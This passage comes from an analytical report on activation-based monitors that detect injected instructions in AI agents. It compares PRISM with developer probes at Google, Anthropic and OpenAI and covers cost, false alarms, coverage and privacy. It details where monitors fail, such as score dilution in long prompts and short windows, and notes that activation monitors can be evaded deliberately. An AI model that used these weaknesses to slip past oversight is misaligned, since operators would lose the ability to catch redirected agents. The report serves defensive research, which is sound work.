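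The difference is larger at run time. PRISM reads 128 activations together and, in training, writes at most 144 tokens about them. An NLA that read the same activations one at a time and wrote about 500 tokens for each would produce 64,000 tokens. Averaging neighbouring activations greatly reduces that number, but Anthropic considers NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring while a model is training.

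Even PRISM would take a lot of compute to run continuously. If an agent wrote a million tokens and PRISM read all of them in blocks of 128, its lists could contain up to 1.1 million tokens. An operator would probably take readings only at certain points, such as after the agent opens outside material and before it does something hard to undo. The agent would then have to wait for the list, and for any second check, before acting.

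Some of these readings would also cover few tokens, because a tool call can be much shorter than 128 tokens. When Gressel and colleagues gave PRISM only the last 32 tokens of each response, its coverage fell to 0.616, and with 16 tokens it fell to 0.528. An interpreter trained on short passages might do better. If the agent writes reasoning before a tool call, the operator could include those tokens too.

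### Monitors that developers run

By 2025, Anthropic and Google had deployed safeguards against misuse of their models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind research that informed the deployment of activation probes in Gemini, Google's main family of models. These probes screen for requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers evaluated them on users' inputs and left the model's outputs to future work.

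In tests, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7 percent of short, harmless coding prompts and 1.23 percent of very long ones. The probes in production may perform differently. Blocking every flagged request at these rates would affect many innocent users, so they also tested a *cascade*. It uses the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low and passes uncertain cases to a language model. When the language model handled about 8 percent of cases, the cascade made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

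Anthropic has tested a similar arrangement against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that screens every exchange and passes those it flags to a second check, which uses more compute and combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a shadow deployment, a trial on real traffic that doesn't affect users, the system flagged 0.05 percent of traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for a system from 2025. It used less than a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent, an instruction monitor in the earlier example would raise 50 false alarms and have a precision of 58 percent.

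Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes on Claude's internal activity to flag possible misuse in real time. Google's probes are also designed to detect misuse. An instruction monitor would instead have to detect that an outsider had redirected an agent working for an honest user.

OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. In July 2026, the model was available only for limited internal use. OpenAI doesn't mention using activations in this monitor.

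Anthropic uses two checks in the auto mode of Claude Code, its coding agent. One scans files, web pages and other tool results for injected instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning telling the agent to keep to the user's request. The other is a classifier, run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that evaluates each action in place of a human before the action takes effect. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

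None of these developers describes a live monitor that lists an agent's instructions. If a probe that needs little compute screened 100,000 sessions first and flagged 1 percent, an interpreter would have to write only about 1,000 lists. It would be safer for the operator to use these lists to explain alarms than to dismiss them. Kale and Vishwanath's retrained probe caught a median of 82 percent of successful attacks in new applications. If the two tools' errors were independent, dismissing every alarm for which the interpreter listed no injection would lower the detection rate to 0.82 × 0.68, or about 56 percent.

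### Longer runs and larger models

The prompts in PRISM's main tests were about 1,000 tokens long. An agent may work through millions of tokens, with relevant instructions spread across many documents and tool results. Gressel and colleagues warn that performance may fall as the context grows and the instructions get farther from the tokens that PRISM reads. PRISM's coverage was already lower, at 0.667, on InjecAgent, a public benchmark of agents that use tools.

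A monitor trained on short inputs can fail on longer ones. In their work on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on short prompts and averaged its scores over all the tokens. It missed 14 percent of short attacks, but 99 percent of attacks inside very long prompts, because averaging diluted the scores of the few harmful tokens. The probe they selected takes the highest score from any window of ten tokens and missed only 3 percent of the long attacks. Training another probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

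PRISM doesn't average over the prompt, so it wouldn't fail in exactly this way. But it depends on the agent's latest tokens carrying information about a rule that may be hundreds of thousands of tokens back. If the rule isn't relevant to the current step, the latest tokens may carry very little information about it. For example, a ban on emailing customers might leave no trace while the agent edits a spreadsheet. The comparison would then flag the ban as missing, even though the agent would still obey it.

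Gressel and colleagues also tested only models with 8 to 9 billion weights. Even among these similarly sized models, coverage varied from 0.767 on Qwen to 0.709 on Gemma and 0.617 on Ministral. They read each model at a different layer, and they don't claim that their method for choosing the layer would work on larger models. Their related-work section cites evidence that activation-based monitors can fail against deliberate evasion.

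### Access and privacy

Only someone who runs a model can record its activations, and training an interpreter like PRISM also requires the model's weights. A company that builds an agent on Claude or Gemini through a public API normally has access to neither the activations nor the weights. It would have to rely on the model's developer to run the monitor, and the developer may not know which instructions the company considers authorised beyond those in the system prompt. A company that runs an open model can train and run the monitor itself, though it would probably have to retrain the interpreter and measure its false alarms again whenever it changed the model.

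Recording activations also creates a privacy risk. One PRISM snapshot is only about a megabyte at two bytes per number, but anyone with the snapshot and a matching interpreter could recover many of the instructions in a proprietary system prompt or a user's request. Deleting names from the saved conversation wouldn't remove them from the activations.

Gressel and colleagues recommend that operators treat activation logs as sensitive data, restrict access to them, keep them for as short a time as possible and tell affected users about the monitoring where appropriate. An operator could go further by discarding each snapshot as soon as the interpreter has processed it. But the lists of recovered instructions would need protection too, since the office assistant's list could reveal the party and that it is a secret.
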